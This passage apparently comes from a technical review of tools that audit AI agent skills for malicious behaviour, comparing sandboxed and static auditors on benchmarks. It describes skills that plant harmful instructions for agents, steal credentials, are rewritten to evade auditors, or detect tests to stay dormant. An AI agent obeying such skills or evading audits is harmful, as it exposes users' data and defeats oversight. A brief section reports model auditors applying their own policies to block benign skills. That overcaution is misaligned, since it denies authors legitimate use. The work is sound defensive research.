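The comparison covered seven configurations of existing auditors, with the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro both designing SkillSentry's tests and judging the evidence. The main summary score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. The closest competitor was skill-vetter, here running in OpenClaw:

| Test set | Auditor | Recall | False-positive rate | F1 |
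|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmfulSkillBench (no benign skills) | SkillSentry | 99.5% | – | – |
| HarmfulSkillBench (no benign skills) | skill-vetter | 89.0% | – | – |
| SkillTrustBench | SkillSentry | 96.1% | 4.2% | 96.1% |
| SkillTrustBench | skill-vetter | 97.5% | 49.5% | 89.3% |
| *MalSkillBench* | SkillSentry | 94.7% | 2.3% | 96.4% |
| *MalSkillBench* | skill-vetter | 98.7% | 3.9% | 97.4% |

On *MalSkillBench*, skill-vetter did better than SkillSentry without running any skills. It missed about one malicious skill in 79, compared with one in 19 for SkillSentry, and blocked 3.9% of benign skills, only slightly more than SkillSentry did. On SkillTrustBench, skill-vetter blocked 49.5% of benign skills. The difference is probably due largely to which benign skills each benchmark contains. SkillSentry's false-positive rate was low on both, which is a better argument for it than its recall.

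Li and colleagues also tested skills that four existing attack methods had rewritten to get past auditors while keeping the harmful behaviour. Most static auditors did badly on these. SkillSentry's recall was at least 98% on three of the four sets and 76% on the other. Its F1 averaged 93.0%, compared with an average of 80.1% for the best competitor on each set. It caught every malicious skill in two sets, but in one of them it also flagged 18% of the benign skills, consistent with 9 out of 50. The researchers do not explain the increase.

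Another test used malicious skills made by inserting a harmful capability into clean ones. On this test, SkillSpector with model review had a higher average F1 than SkillSentry (89.6% against 86.3%), but it also flagged 29.5% of benign skills, while SkillSentry flagged 3.9%.

SkillSentry depends heavily on reading the package first. When it ran skills without that reading to guide the tests, recall fell from around 95% to 8% on SkillTrustBench and 4% on MalSkillBench. These percentages are consistent with detecting 2 and 1 out of 25 malicious skills, and most of the stripped-down versions seem to have been tested on samples of about that size. Small differences between those versions therefore mean little, but a drop this large is unlikely to be chance. If the reading stage finds nothing suspicious in a malicious skill, SkillSentry will probably never set up the test that would expose it.

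The other parts mostly reduce false alarms. Without the verifier, the average false-positive rate on the two mixed sets rose from 3.2% to 34.1%, and without the comparison runs it rose to 10%. Removing the decoys lowered the average F1 from 96.3% to 85.5%.

The choice of model also affects the results. F1 on SkillTrustBench fell as low as 81.8% when other models replaced DeepSeek. Scores averaged 73.9% when one model designed the tests and another judged the evidence, compared with 93.6% when the same model did both. Li and colleagues suggest that the two models may interpret the contract differently.

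The results tables have no column for unresolved skills, so it isn't clear how often SkillSentry failed to complete a test or how those cases count toward the scores.

### SkillDetonate: following marked data

*Cloak and Detonate* (Ji, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillDetonate, an auditor that runs an ordinary agent with the skill in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the skill can do no real damage. SkillDetonate decides which effects are harmful by checking them against two fixed policies, rather than by inferring what the task requires.

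Whenever the agent or a script opens a file, an intermediate layer decides what to return. The skill's own files open normally. For files on a list of sensitive ones, such as login keys, the layer returns a marker in place of the contents, so the run never exposes a real secret. For any other file, the layer reports that the file does not exist.

SkillDetonate then follows the markers by recording which programs read and write which files. Once a program has read a marked file, SkillDetonate treats every file the program writes afterwards as marked too. It doesn't need to recognise the data, so a compressed or encrypted copy remains marked. The rule can also mark harmless files, such as a log written by a program that read a key to log in. Within a single program, SkillDetonate follows individual values.

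The agent is harder to monitor because a system that records file and network operations cannot trace how information passes through a language model. SkillDetonate gets around this by ensuring that the agent sees only the marker. If the marker later appears in one of the agent's commands or messages, the data must have come from the sensitive file.

Under the confidentiality policy, SkillDetonate reports a violation when marked data goes to an outside address that is not on an approved list. The integrity policy covers damage to the machine. Once the agent has read the skill, writing outside approved folders because of the skill is a violation, and so is installing or running a program from an untrusted source. SkillDetonate also observes the effects of any new instruction files the skill creates during the run, by treating them as part of the skill and giving them to the agent in the same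 session.

Fixed policies make the verdict easy to explain, but someone has to decide in advance what is sensitive. The CSV skill steals an ordinary table, which would not be on a list of login keys and configuration files. SkillDetonate would probably miss both versions unless whoever configured it had added the table to the list. SkillSentry should be able to report either version, because it would compare the upload with what a summary requires. That assumes the agent uploads the table during the test and the contract doesn't accept the upload as validation.

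SkillDetonate detected an average of 96.7% of 150 malicious test skills, each tested in its original form and two rewritten forms. The rate varied little between forms (98.0%, 96.7% and 95.3%). It also caught 89.3% of the skills produced by a separate rewriting method. The 2% false-positive rate comes from 3 false alarms in 150 benign cases, which appear to be 50 skills in three forms each. That is a small sample for predicting false alarms across the tens of thousands of skills a hub would scan, and none of the benign skills came from a real hub.

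Removing either of SkillDetonate's two main components worsened its results. Without tracking marked data, it still detected 95.8% of the malicious skills, but its false-positive rate rose to 16% because it could no longer distinguish a skill that reads a password and uses the network from one that sends the password away. When it stopped passing newly written instructions to the agent, its average detection rate fell to 74.7%.

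Detection was lower on real malicious skills, at 87.3% averaged over the same three forms. These skills came from the 703 hub skills in *MalSkillBench*, of which Ji and colleagues kept the 622 whose harmful effect they could reproduce in a single Linux sandbox. They argue that excluding the rest makes their recall estimate a lower bound. It seems to me that the exclusion raises the estimate instead, since a hub would also have to audit the skills that don't run in the sandbox. If SkillDetonate had missed all 81 excluded skills, its detection rate on the unmodified skills would be about 78%. The result also depends heavily on a few campaigns, because many of the 703 skills are duplicates.

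### A hybrid auditor with a restricted run

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui et al., 2026) combines a static audit with a more cautious run of the skill. The static stage applies 58,674 rules, most of them written for malicious software in general, and passes on the matches as evidence without giving a verdict.

In the second stage, Claude Opus 4.8 works through the skill in a sandbox for up to 300 seconds, with instructions to do only what is safe. It may run tests, validation commands and dry runs with dummy data, but it must skip anything that would use real credentials, send data away or run unknown remote code. It records each command or instruction it skips and why. The sandbox separately logs system calls, network traffic and file changes.

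A scoring program groups this evidence into patterns, such as downloading a file and then executing it. Each pattern starts with 40, 70 or 100 points depending on its severity. The program then adjusts the points for the quality of the evidence. Behaviour that the sandbox observed keeps its full score, or gains 15% if several independent records support it. A security warning from the agent that nothing in the skill supports is cut to 45% and capped at 25 points. A dangerous instruction that the agent found in the skill and refused to carry out gets at least 85. The total is

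score = min(100, highest + 0.1 × (sum of the others) + bonus)

where the bonus is 0, 5, 10 or 15 points, depending on how many independent groups of evidence there are. If the sandbox observes one medium-severity pattern worth 70 points and one low-severity pattern worth 40, the score is 74 before any bonus. A score of 35 or more counts as malicious. Truong-Le and colleagues describe the score as a heuristic and did not test how much the results depend on the chosen numbers.

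In the last stage, a planning agent assigns questions to several smaller agents, which examine the static findings, the runtime evidence, the skill's files and published threat reports. An evaluator then gives the verdict. To measure what each kind of evidence adds, Truong-Le and colleagues gave this last stage different inputs for the same 140 skills:

| Evidence in addition to the skill's files | Malicious skills caught, of 80 | Benign skills flagged, of 60 | F1 |
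|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 21 | 0.70 |
| Static findings | 28 | 3 | 0.50 |
| Runtime evidence | 63 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Both | 68 | 5 | 0.89 |

Runtime evidence raised F1 from 0.70 to 0.85 because the auditor caught more malicious skills and produced far fewer false alarms. Giving the auditor static findings without runtime evidence cut the number of malicious skills it caught almost in half. Perhaps the agents were more likely to judge a skill safe when the static rules matched nothing serious. Adding static findings to the runtime evidence helped the auditor catch five more malicious skills with no new false alarms.

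Some of the gain may come from having a second, probably stronger model read the skill, rather than from running it. The runtime evidence includes what Claude Opus 4.8 wrote after reading the skill, including which instructions it refused to follow and why. The last stage used open Qwen models, the largest with 122 billion parameters. The experiment cannot separate the effect of Opus's reading from that of the logs. A useful comparison would give the last stage Opus's opinion of the skill without a run.

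One of the five false alarms shows how the stages can conflict. The skill looks up research, and its setup instructions include an installation command that downloads and runs a script from the vendor. The skill also sends its access key to the service it uses. Its runtime score was 27.5, below the threshold. The report classified the installation command as benign in one finding and as remote code execution in another, and the evaluator gave the skill a final score of 92 and a verdict of malware.

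Cisco's skill-scanner, with an 8-billion-parameter model, caught as many malicious skills as the full hybrid auditor but flagged 40 of the 60 benign ones, while the hybrid auditor flagged 5. The hybrid auditor used much larger models, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from its design. Some benign labels may also be wrong, since 200 of the 300 benign skills in the full collection came from a curated list that the researchers had not checked for security.

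### Behaviour that never occurs during the audit

Most of the real malicious skills that SkillDetonate missed failed to act because the agent read the harmful instruction but did not follow it. The agent may have judged the step unnecessary or dangerous. A more careful agent in the sandbox therefore reveals less about what a skill would do to a user with a less careful agent. Code depends less on the agent's judgement once it starts running. *MalSkillBench* ran candidate malicious skills in a sandbox and observed the intended behaviour in 94.5% of those with harmful code but only 75.8% of those with harmful instructions. Some of the failures may have been badly made attacks, but the difference suggests that dynamic auditors will have more trouble with harmful instructions than with harmful code.

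One remedy is to count a refusal as evidence, as Truong-Le and colleagues do with their record of skipped actions. *Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) has a separate verdict of "harmful blocked" for skills whose harmful part came to light before the agent refused to run it. In their example, the agent inspected a report-writing skill, found that a helper script would send away its login file, and stopped. The auditor still labelled the skill malicious, whereas SkillSentry would need a completed effect. Counting refusals recovers some of the misses, but the verdict then depends partly on the agent's reading of the skill, which is the kind of evidence dynamic auditing was supposed to improve on.

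Ji and colleagues propose the opposite remedy, an agent trained to carry out every instruction it reads. They compare it to forced execution in malware analysis, where analysts make a program run branches it would not normally take. As far as their paper indicates, nobody has built such an agent for skills yet.

Other misses occurred because the malicious skill did nothing without a server that had since gone offline, or an account or access key that the sandbox didn't have. SkillSentry simulates missing services with a language model, and Lan and Xiao replace some applications, such as an email program, with fake versions that record what the skill tries to do. Both approaches depend on guessing correctly what the skill expects to find. This is harder if the harmful behaviour starts only after several sessions, or if the skill can detect that it is in a test. Ji and colleagues conclude that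 no sandbox is guaranteed to reveal every behaviour that a skill's author has made conditional.

A run without harmful effects is therefore ambiguous, and the auditors handle this differently. SkillDetonate has only two verdicts, malicious and safe, so it classifies a skill as safe if the agent ignored the skill's harmful instruction. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Instructions to Exploits*, apply a stricter standard when they run skills to check a static auditor's findings. They plant fake credentials with unique values, give the agent an ordinary request that should lead it to the suspicious step, and classify each finding as confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. A finding counts as refuted only if the run reached the suspicious step under complete monitoring and the predicted harm did not follow. If the agent refused, the run timed out or the monitoring had gaps, the finding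 is inconclusive.

Such a standard makes the results more trustworthy but leaves a hub with more undecided skills. Some runs fail for trivial reasons, such as a missing file, so Lan and Xiao have a language model diagnose the problem, repair the setup and try again a limited number of times. A hub would still need to decide what to do with the skills that remain undecided, and publishing them would mean treating an incomplete audit as a pass.

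An agent may also behave differently each time it runs the same skill. It may open different files, skip a step or refuse something it accepted earlier. Truong-Le and colleagues ran each skill once and reused the saved evidence. This makes their comparison of evidence sources cleaner, but it doesn't show whether a second run would have caught the same 68 skills. In SkillSentry's comparison, something the agent happens to do only in the run with the skill can look like an effect of the skill. SkillSentry requires that something in the package explain the effect, which should rule out many of these accidents. Repeating the runs would help with both problems, but it would take more time and compute.

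### Time and cost

On a sample of 200 skills from SkillTrustBench, SkillSentry took an average of 119 seconds and about 195,000 tokens per skill. AI-Infra-Guard, which only reads a skill, needed about as much with GPT-5.4 in tests by Yang and colleagues. A dynamic audit therefore doesn't necessarily take much more time or many more tokens than a thorough static one, although the two studies used different models and skills. SkillSentry's time per skill also varied with the test set, dropping to 52 seconds on HarmfulSkillBench.

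SkillDetonate is slower, at 153 seconds per skill, but uses only about 14,100 tokens because fixed policies make the decision. Auditing one skill at a time, it would take 151 days to get through the 85,130 ClawHub skills that Yang and colleagues collected, and SkillSentry would take 118 days. A hub can run many sandboxes in parallel, but it has to isolate each one and reset it afterwards. The hybrid auditor's last stage alone took a median of 109 seconds, and the run before it could take up to 300 seconds. Truong-Le and colleagues did not record the total time.

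Running only the skills that a static auditor flags as suspicious saves time. Zhao and colleagues used a static auditor to select 2,473 candidates from 66,157 ClawHub skills. They then ran the candidates, reviewed the evidence by hand, and confirmed 627 as malicious. At SkillDetonate's speed, running the 2,473 candidates one after another would take a little over four days, compared with 117 days for the whole collection. But any malicious skill that the static auditor passes never reaches the sandbox, so the hub relies on text alone to catch it.

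### Whether anyone revised skills against these auditors

None of the three main auditors has faced an attacker who revised skills in response to that auditor's own verdicts. Truong-Le and colleagues state this as a limitation. SkillSentry's tests used rewritten skills from existing attack methods, and nobody revised them further in response to its verdicts. In the study by Ji and colleagues, skills were rewritten to evade static auditors and then given to SkillDetonate. Its detection stayed steady across the different forms, which is good evidence that it doesn't rely on the surface features that static auditors look for. An attacker targeting SkillDetonate would instead try to keep the harmful effect from occurring during the audit, and its misses on real skills suggest that the effect sometimes fails to occur even when nobody is trying to prevent it.

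Lan and Xiao report testing their dynamic auditor against attacks they call "self-evolving". It caught 19 or 20 of 20 malicious skills in every round, while the number caught by two static auditors fell to zero. But the feedback that guided the attacker's revisions came from static auditors. The skills might have changed quite differently if the attacker had been trying to get past the dynamic auditor.

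*Defense-as-Skill* (2026) shows that such a test is feasible. It describes a guard that works while an agent is using a skill, not an auditor, but its evaluation includes rerunning the original attack procedure against the finished guard. With the guard, the success rate fell from 43.3% to 8.3% for attacks on privacy and data flow, but only from 53.3% to 43.3% in the hardest category. There are no comparable figures for SkillSentry, SkillDetonate or the hybrid auditor.

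## Measuring an auditor on a fixed set of skills

Researchers usually judge an auditor's strength by its accuracy on a fixed test set, a collection of labelled skills that does not change in response to the auditor. They run the auditor on every skill and compare its verdicts with the labels. The scores depend on where the skills came from, who labelled them and what share is malicious, and studies differ on all three.

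### Four counts and the scores they give

Yang and colleagues tested six auditors on 886 malicious and 591 benign skills. The best result came from skill-vetter, the auditor that is itself a skill, using the open model Qwen3.6:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills | 822 | 62 |
| Benign skills | 37 | 552 |

Recall is the share of malicious skills that the auditor blocks, here 822 / (822 + 62), or 93.0%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign skills that it blocks, 37 / (37 + 552), or 6.3%. Precision is the share of blocked skills that are malicious, 822 / (822 + 37), or 95.7%. F1 combines precision and recall:

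F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.943

The counts add up to 1,473 instead of 1,477 because four audits failed, and Yang and colleagues leave failed audits out of the rates. The exclusion barely changes skill-vetter's rates. For the rule-based auditor skillscan-security, though, audits of 53 malicious skills failed, and its recall of 85.1% would drop to 80.0% if those audits counted as misses.

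F1 doesn't count the benign skills that an auditor correctly allows, so an auditor that blocks too much can still score well. Blocking all 1,477 skills would give an F1 of 0.75, because 60% of them are malicious. Skillscan-security scored barely higher, at 0.771. On *MalSkillBench*, a tool for detecting prompt injection flagged all 7,944 skills and got an F1 of 66.4%, while VirusTotal, which wrongly flagged only four benign skills, got 35.5%.

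Recall and the false-positive rate are safer to compare across test sets. Unlike precision and F1, they don't depend on the share of malicious skills in the set, because each is calculated from only one row of the table.

### How MalSkillBench checks that a skill is malicious

Of the 3,944 malicious skills in *MalSkillBench*, 703 came from hubs and 27 from the test suites of existing tools. A language model generated the other 3,214, which cover 108 combinations of attack channel, type of harm and position in the package.

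Each generated skill comes with a list of effects it should have, such as contacting a particular domain or opening a particular file. A coding agent in an isolated container receives an ordinary request that matches the skill's advertised purpose. For up to six minutes, monitoring tools record the agent's network connections, its file accesses and the programs it runs. A program then searches the records for the listed effects, and a language model separately judges whether the expected behaviour occurred. The skill enters the benchmark if the program finds at least one effect or the model is at least 70% confident that one occurred. Of 3,757 candidates, 3,214 passed, some after revision.

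Harmful code usually leaves plenty of evidence, with a median of seven matching effects per skill. Instructions that only change what the agent writes leave no such trace, so the model has to judge the agent's answer. A skill of this type also passes verification if the agent notices the malicious instruction and refuses it. This is reasonable for labelling, since a failed attack is still malicious, but "runtime-verified" does not always mean that harm occurred. The rule may also favour attacks that a language model can easily recognise, which would make the set easier for auditors that use one.

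Requiring that something happen during a short run probably helps dynamic auditors too, including SkillSentry, because it removes many skills that would have stayed dormant in their own sandboxes.

Only the generated skills went through this process. Two researchers reviewed the 703 hub skills by reading them. They also checked 300 generated skills and agreed with each other on all of them, though they could see the automated evidence while checking.

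The benign half consists of the 4,000 most downloaded skills on ClawHub, which the researchers treat as benign because they are popular and had passed ClawHub's own screening. Popular skills are a demanding test because they often install software and use passwords. But this choice probably favours VirusTotal, which was part of that screening. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that VirusTotal failed 36.2% of the 12,213 ClawHub skills with available VirusTotal results. VirusTotal's four false alarms on the 4,000 benign skills are hard to reconcile with that rate unless the screening had already removed most of what it would flag.

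### Skills from hubs and skills made for testing

The 703 hub skills are much less varied than the generated ones. Two accounts published 81% of them, and 609 have the same purpose, which is to deliver malware. The same auditors therefore score very differently on the hub skills and on the complete set of malicious skills:

| Auditor | Recall on all 3,944 | Recall on the 703 hub skills |
|---|---|---|
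| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% |
| skill-scanner with a model | 92.7% | 98.2% |

VirusTotal caught 99.3% of the hub skills that deliver malware but only 9.1% (3 of 33) of those that steal credentials. Its high recall on the hub skills is therefore weak evidence that it protects against other attacks.

Synthetic skills cover more kinds of attack, but they reflect what the benchmark's makers thought of. Yang and colleagues observe that each synthetic set follows its own designs, so its skills resemble one another and differ from those in other sets. In their tests, scores tended to be lower and more spread out on hub skills than on synthetic ones.

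Most of the malicious skills in SkillTrustBench, the benchmark SkillSentry and SkillLite used for many of their reported results, are also synthetic. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) introduces it as 5,520 cases drawn from 62,652 marketplace skills and covering nine kinds of threat. Yang and colleagues counted 2,783 synthetic malicious skills in it and 37 from hubs. Two of those 37 were left after they removed duplicates across all their datasets.

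Tencent's Zhuque Lab makes both SkillTrustBench and the auditor AI-Infra-Guard. The public leaderboard runs AI-Infra-Guard with different models, and the best of them exceed 0.98 on a measure called "loose F1". On 300 skills from the same benchmark, Yang and colleagues obtained ordinary F1 scores of 0.868 to 0.933 for AI-Infra-Guard with three models. The models and the scoring differ, so the gap doesn't show that the leaderboard is wrong. But the leaderboard can only rank models because it uses a single auditor, so adding other companies' auditors would be useful.

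### Disputed labels

Yang and colleagues upheld only 95 of Liu and colleagues' 157 labels. They also checked the 193 distinct hub skills in *MalSkillBench* and upheld the labels of 148. In total, they did not uphold 107 of the 350 labels, all of which researchers had originally reviewed by hand.

Disagreement on this scale can be larger than the differences between auditors. Suppose an auditor agreed with Yang and colleagues about the 157 skills, blocking the 95 malicious ones and allowing the 34 benign ones. Its recall under the original labels would be between 61% and 78%, depending on how many of the 28 in between it blocked.

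Yang and colleagues left the suspicious and risky skills out of their test because the auditors don't distinguish those categories. This makes the scores cleaner, but a hub has to judge these difficult cases too. The test did include the 34 and 19 skills that they had relabelled as benign. These are probably the hardest benign skills in the set, since other experts had taken them for malware.

The synthetic labels were not perfect either. When the researchers later examined the auditors' misses, they could not identify any malicious content in six synthetic skills, two of which came from MalSkillBench.

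### Six auditors with three models

The comparison covered the four open-source auditors that hubs use and two that no hub uses, skillscan-security and skill-vetter. Each cell gives recall, then the false-positive rate:

| Auditor | Rules only | Qwen3.6 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own engine | 7.4%, 0% | – | – | – |
| skillscan-security | 85.1%, 50.4% | – | – | – |
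| skill-scanner | 36.1%, 12.0% | 95.1%, 17.8% | 94.1%, 17.6% | 88.1%, 16.6% |
| SkillSpector | 52.0%, 17.3% | 68.7%, 7.0% | 85.8%, 10.3% | 94.2%, 22.2% |
| skill-vetter | – | 93.0%, 6.3% | 92.4%, 7.1% | 94.6%, 30.8% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | – | 87.5%, 13.6% | 79.8%, 7.3% | 86.1%, 8.5% |

Among the auditors that hubs use, skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 has the highest F1, at 0.919. It misses fewer malicious skills than skill-vetter with the same model, but it blocks nearly three times as many benign ones.

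ClawHub's engine never blocked a benign skill, but it caught only 66 malicious ones, about 61 of which were hub skills from MalSkillBench. It caught none of the 95 malicious skills that Liu and colleagues had found on other hubs. The engine seems to recognise little beyond campaigns that have already hit ClawHub.

Adding a model raised recall for both auditors that can run without one. The choice of model matters almost as much, and a more expensive model is not always better. Switching skill-vetter from Qwen3.6 to GPT-5.4 raised its recall by 1.6 points but increased its false-positive rate from 6.3% to 30.8%.

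The totals also hide large differences between datasets. AI-Infra-Guard with DeepSeek caught 96.8% of the malicious skills in the OASB benchmark but only 9.5% of the 95 from Liu and colleagues, so testing it on just one of these sets would have been badly misleading.

Individual verdicts are less stable than the scores. When Yang and colleagues ran each model-based auditor three times with Qwen3.6, F1 varied little because gains on some skills offset losses on others. But AI-Infra-Guard changed its verdict between runs on 64.3% of the 129 hub skills in the relabelled Liu collection, and skill-vetter on 33.3%, so the verdict on a particular skill depends partly on chance. Verdicts on the synthetic sets changed less often.

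### Why auditors block benign skills

Yang and colleagues classified 2,790 findings by hand to explain the false alarms. The largest group, 36%, concerned access to passwords, settings or other local data. In nearly half of that group, the auditors had flagged ordinary contact between a skill and its own service. For example, one auditor blocked a skill that makes phone calls because it sent an access key to the company that had issued it.

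Another 19% concerned code that an attacker might be able to exploit, such as code that runs shell commands. An attacker could control the input in only 1% of these, and even then the skill would be vulnerable rather than malicious. Mismatches between a skill's description and its behaviour made up 12%, and many of them were poor documentation.

Instructions written in a commanding tone made up a further 10%. One skill told the agent to continue to the next phase of a task without asking the user again, and an auditor flagged this as an attempt to bypass the user's permission. Some models also applied their own safety policies. For example, SkillSpector with GPT-5.4 flagged a trading skill because it lacked risk warnings.

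In most of these cases the auditor had detected something real but misjudged whether the skill's purpose explained it.

### Why auditors miss malicious skills

Auditors that use only rules mostly miss malicious skills because no rule matches the harmful part. In most misses by model-based auditors (64% to 90%, depending on the auditor), the auditor identified the harmful behaviour but still allowed the skill.

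Skill-vetter did this in 151 of its 177 misses across the three models. In 92 of them, it dismissed malicious instructions because the package contained no executable code to carry them out, which ignores attacks made through instructions alone. In 19 others, it told the user to fix the problem before installing the skill but didn't block the installation.

SkillSpector and skill-scanner more often underrated the severity of the harmful behaviour. Raising the severities would not help much. For example, a skillscan-security rule for undeclared network access matches 48.3% of malicious skills but also 29.3% of benign ones, so letting it block a skill by itself would stop many honest authors.

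*SkillGate* (2026) reports a similar failure in a tool it calls SkillScanner. Although GPT-5.4-mini reviewed every file, the tool's recall was only 18% because its verdict still depended on a conservative severity rule. SkillGate left the decision to the same model and reached about 77% recall with a third as many model calls.

The remaining misses have more ordinary causes. In 39 of the 66 cases where skill-scanner detected nothing harmful, the tool had not given the model the skill's instructions.

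### What better prompts changed

Yang and colleagues used these results to write two additions to skill-vetter's instructions. The first tells the auditor not to dismiss an attack it has identified just because the package has no code, the harm comes later, the problem affects only the agent's answers, or someone could repair the skill. The second lists things that don't justify a block on their own, such as normal logins, vulnerabilities and incomplete documentation.

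The new version was tested on skills that had not been used in the analysis. False alarms fell most with GPT-5.4 on MalSkillBench, where skill-vetter blocked an average of 8.7 of 150 benign skills, down from 66.3. Misses also fell, from 10.7 to 6.3 out of 150. Average F1 rose in eight of the nine combinations of model and test set, by as much as 0.227.

The ninth combination is the most worrying. The researchers had added 154 malicious skills from SkillSafetyBench, a benchmark they had not used in their earlier work and which was originally built to measure how agents respond to harmful skills. Skill-vetter with Qwen3.6, the best performer in the main comparison, missed an average of 109 of them. Its recall was about 29%, compared with 93.0% on the other seven sets. With the new instructions, it did slightly worse, missing 114.

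With DeepSeek, misses on the same benchmark fell from 103 to about 65, so the prompts carry over to some extent. But recall on the next benchmark was 29%, far lower than anyone would have expected from the 93.0%.

### From the test set to a hub

About 60% of the skills in the main comparison are malicious, and the share on a real hub is far smaller. The effect on precision follows from the definitions. If π is the prevalence, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

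precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

Liu and colleagues measured a prevalence of 0.16% for malicious skills. At that rate, a hub with 100,000 skills would have 160 malicious ones and 99,840 benign ones. An auditor with skill-vetter's best rates would block about 149 of the malicious skills (93.0%) and about 6,290 of the benign ones (6.3%). Only 2.3% of the blocked skills would be malicious, compared with 95.7% on the test set.

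The prevalence of 0.16% is a lower bound from a single measurement of two hubs, so the true precision could be higher. It could also be lower if Yang and colleagues are right about the labels:

| Prevalence | Malicious skills blocked | Benign skills blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.097% (the 95 labels that Yang and colleagues upheld) | 90 | 6,294 | 1.4% |
| 0.16% (Liu and colleagues) | 149 | 6,290 | 2.3% |
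| 2% (Snyk's count on ClawHub) | 1,860 | 6,174 | 23% |
| 60% (the test set) | 55,800 | 2,520 | 96% |

Such an auditor could still be useful for choosing which skills people should check. Reviewers who examined only the blocked skills would read about 6,400 instead of 100,000, and those would include 149 of the 160 malicious ones. As an automatic gate, however, the auditor would block about 42 benign skills for every malicious one.

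For half of the blocked skills to be malicious at a prevalence of 0.16%, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.15%, or one benign skill in 670. A test with 591 benign skills is too small to confirm a rate that low. Even ClawHub's engine, which raised no false alarms in the test, could have a true rate of up to about 0.5% (at 95% confidence). On the same hub of 100,000 skills, that would mean up to 500 false alarms for the 12 malicious skills it would catch.

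All of this assumes that an auditor blocks benign skills on a hub as often as it blocks those in the test, but SkillSpector's results suggest otherwise. It blocked between 7% and 22% of benign skills in the test, depending on the model, yet recommended against installing 45.8% of the skills on ClawHub. No plausible share of malicious skills on ClawHub would explain the difference.

### One auditor in three studies

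Cisco's skill-scanner shows how far the false-positive rate can move from one study to another. Three groups have tested the version that uses a language model:

| Study | Model | Benign skills | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3.6, DeepSeek-V4-Flash or GPT-5.4 | 591 from seven test sets | 88–95% | 17–18% |
| *MalSkillBench* | GPT-5.4-mini | 4,000 most downloaded on ClawHub | 92.7% | 36.6% |
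| Truong-Le and colleagues | Qwen3:8B | 60, many without an independent check | 85% | 67% |

Both the models and the benign skills differ, so the table alone doesn't show how much each contributes to the difference in results. However, Yang and colleagues drew 150 of their benign skills at random from the 4,000 in *MalSkillBench*. Their recall and F1 figures imply that skill-scanner blocked roughly 12% to 17% of those 150, depending on the model, compared with 36.6% of the full 4,000. Because the 150 are a random sample of the same pool, most of this gap must come from the model, the tool's version or its settings.

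A better model might not solve the problem, even though the smallest model also has the worst result in the table. Truong-Le and colleagues found that skill-scanner flagged 55% of the same 60 benign skills without any model. In that test, they counted any alert, regardless of severity, as a block. This rule was much stricter than the one Yang and colleagues used, and they chose it because it worked best on a separate development set. They also found that the number of alerts was a poor guide to malice. A general-purpose scanner for malware patterns raised an average of 106 alerts on benign skills and 60 on malicious ones, perhaps because the benign packages were larger.

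*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) reports that the auditor SkillFortify raised no false alarms on 270 benign skills. Those skills were synthetic and built to contain no malicious behaviour. According to the paper, skills from real installations, which often run other programs and use the network, would be a harder test.

### Skills from an unfamiliar source

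*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a different benchmark from MalSkillBench, directly tests whether accuracy on one collection of skills carries over to another. It combines 7,505 malicious and 2,235 benign skills from several public sources. The researchers trained three text classifiers on labelled examples to tell malicious skills from benign ones, and split the skills into training and test sets in different ways.

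When the skills were divided at random into training and test sets, the classifiers scored between 0.882 and 0.932 on macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for malicious and benign skills. When the test skills came from sources absent from the training set, the scores fell to between 0.653 and 0.665. The strongest classifier still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills from unfamiliar sources, but it also flagged 62.4% of the benign ones.

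Keeping structurally related skills together lowered the strongest classifier's score only from 0.932 to 0.916, so near-copies of the same skill in both sets are not the main explanation. The classifiers had probably learned what skills from each source look like, which helps on a random split but is useless or harmful on a new source.

The same thing could happen to an auditor whose designers adjust its rules or prompts until it does well on a particular benchmark. Setting aside a whole source of skills for a final test would reveal the problem, but setting aside skills from the same benchmark would not. Skill-vetter's result on SkillSafetyBench is an example of what a test on a separate source can find.

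### Five scanners on the same 27,111 skills

Skills on a real hub have no labels to check auditors' verdicts against, but researchers can see whether auditors agree. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five auditors on 27,111 skills from skills.sh. Three were the hub's own, and the others were Cisco's skill-scanner and a classifier the researchers built with GPT-5.3.

At least one of the five auditors flagged 8,402 of the skills, or 31%. Of these, 6,032 were flagged by only one auditor and 33 by all five.

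Some disagreement is expected because the auditors look for different things. A skill with a careless dependency may deserve a warning from one tool and not from another. But even the two general-purpose auditors overlap little. The GPT-5.3 classifier flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's tool flagged. It flagged 27% of skills.sh skills overall, so the overlap would have been nearly as large if the two tools' flags were unrelated.

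Low agreement between auditors means that a user who sees one warning on a skill should not assume that another auditor would confirm it. It also means that counting every skill with any warning as malicious would greatly exaggerate the danger. Low agreement cannot show which auditor is right.

### What the surrounding repository adds

Many skills on skills.sh are part of larger software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. An auditor that checks only the skill's folder misses the rest of the project, which may explain why the skill needs a password or runs a server command. Holzbauer and colleagues therefore re-examined skills that both Cisco's tool and their own classifier had rated high risk, this time along with their repositories.

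The researchers sampled 3,000 pairs of a skill and a repository and could examine 2,887. For each pair, a language model read parts of SKILL.md, the repository's introductory file and up to three other files, then assessed whether the skill fitted the repository's subject and code and whether the repository itself looked malicious. About 72% of the skills matched the repository's subject at least moderately. Only 15 pairs, or 0.52%, remained suspicious.

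The check costs about one cent per pair, and a hub could easily add it to an existing audit. It probably clears many false alarms. However, the researchers had no reliable labels to test it against, so the 0.52% is not an estimate of how many flagged skills are malicious. Two of the researchers inspected the 18 repositories still available from a random sample of 20 and judged them all benign. With a sample that small, up to about 15% of the flagged repositories could still be malicious.

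The rule for clearing a skill is also lenient. A skill stayed on the list only if its repository looked suspicious, so a malicious skill in an innocent-looking project would be cleared. Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could build such a project. Their method also excludes ClawHub, where the ClawHavoc skills appeared, because skills there have no linked repository to examine.

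## Measuring an auditor against an author who revises

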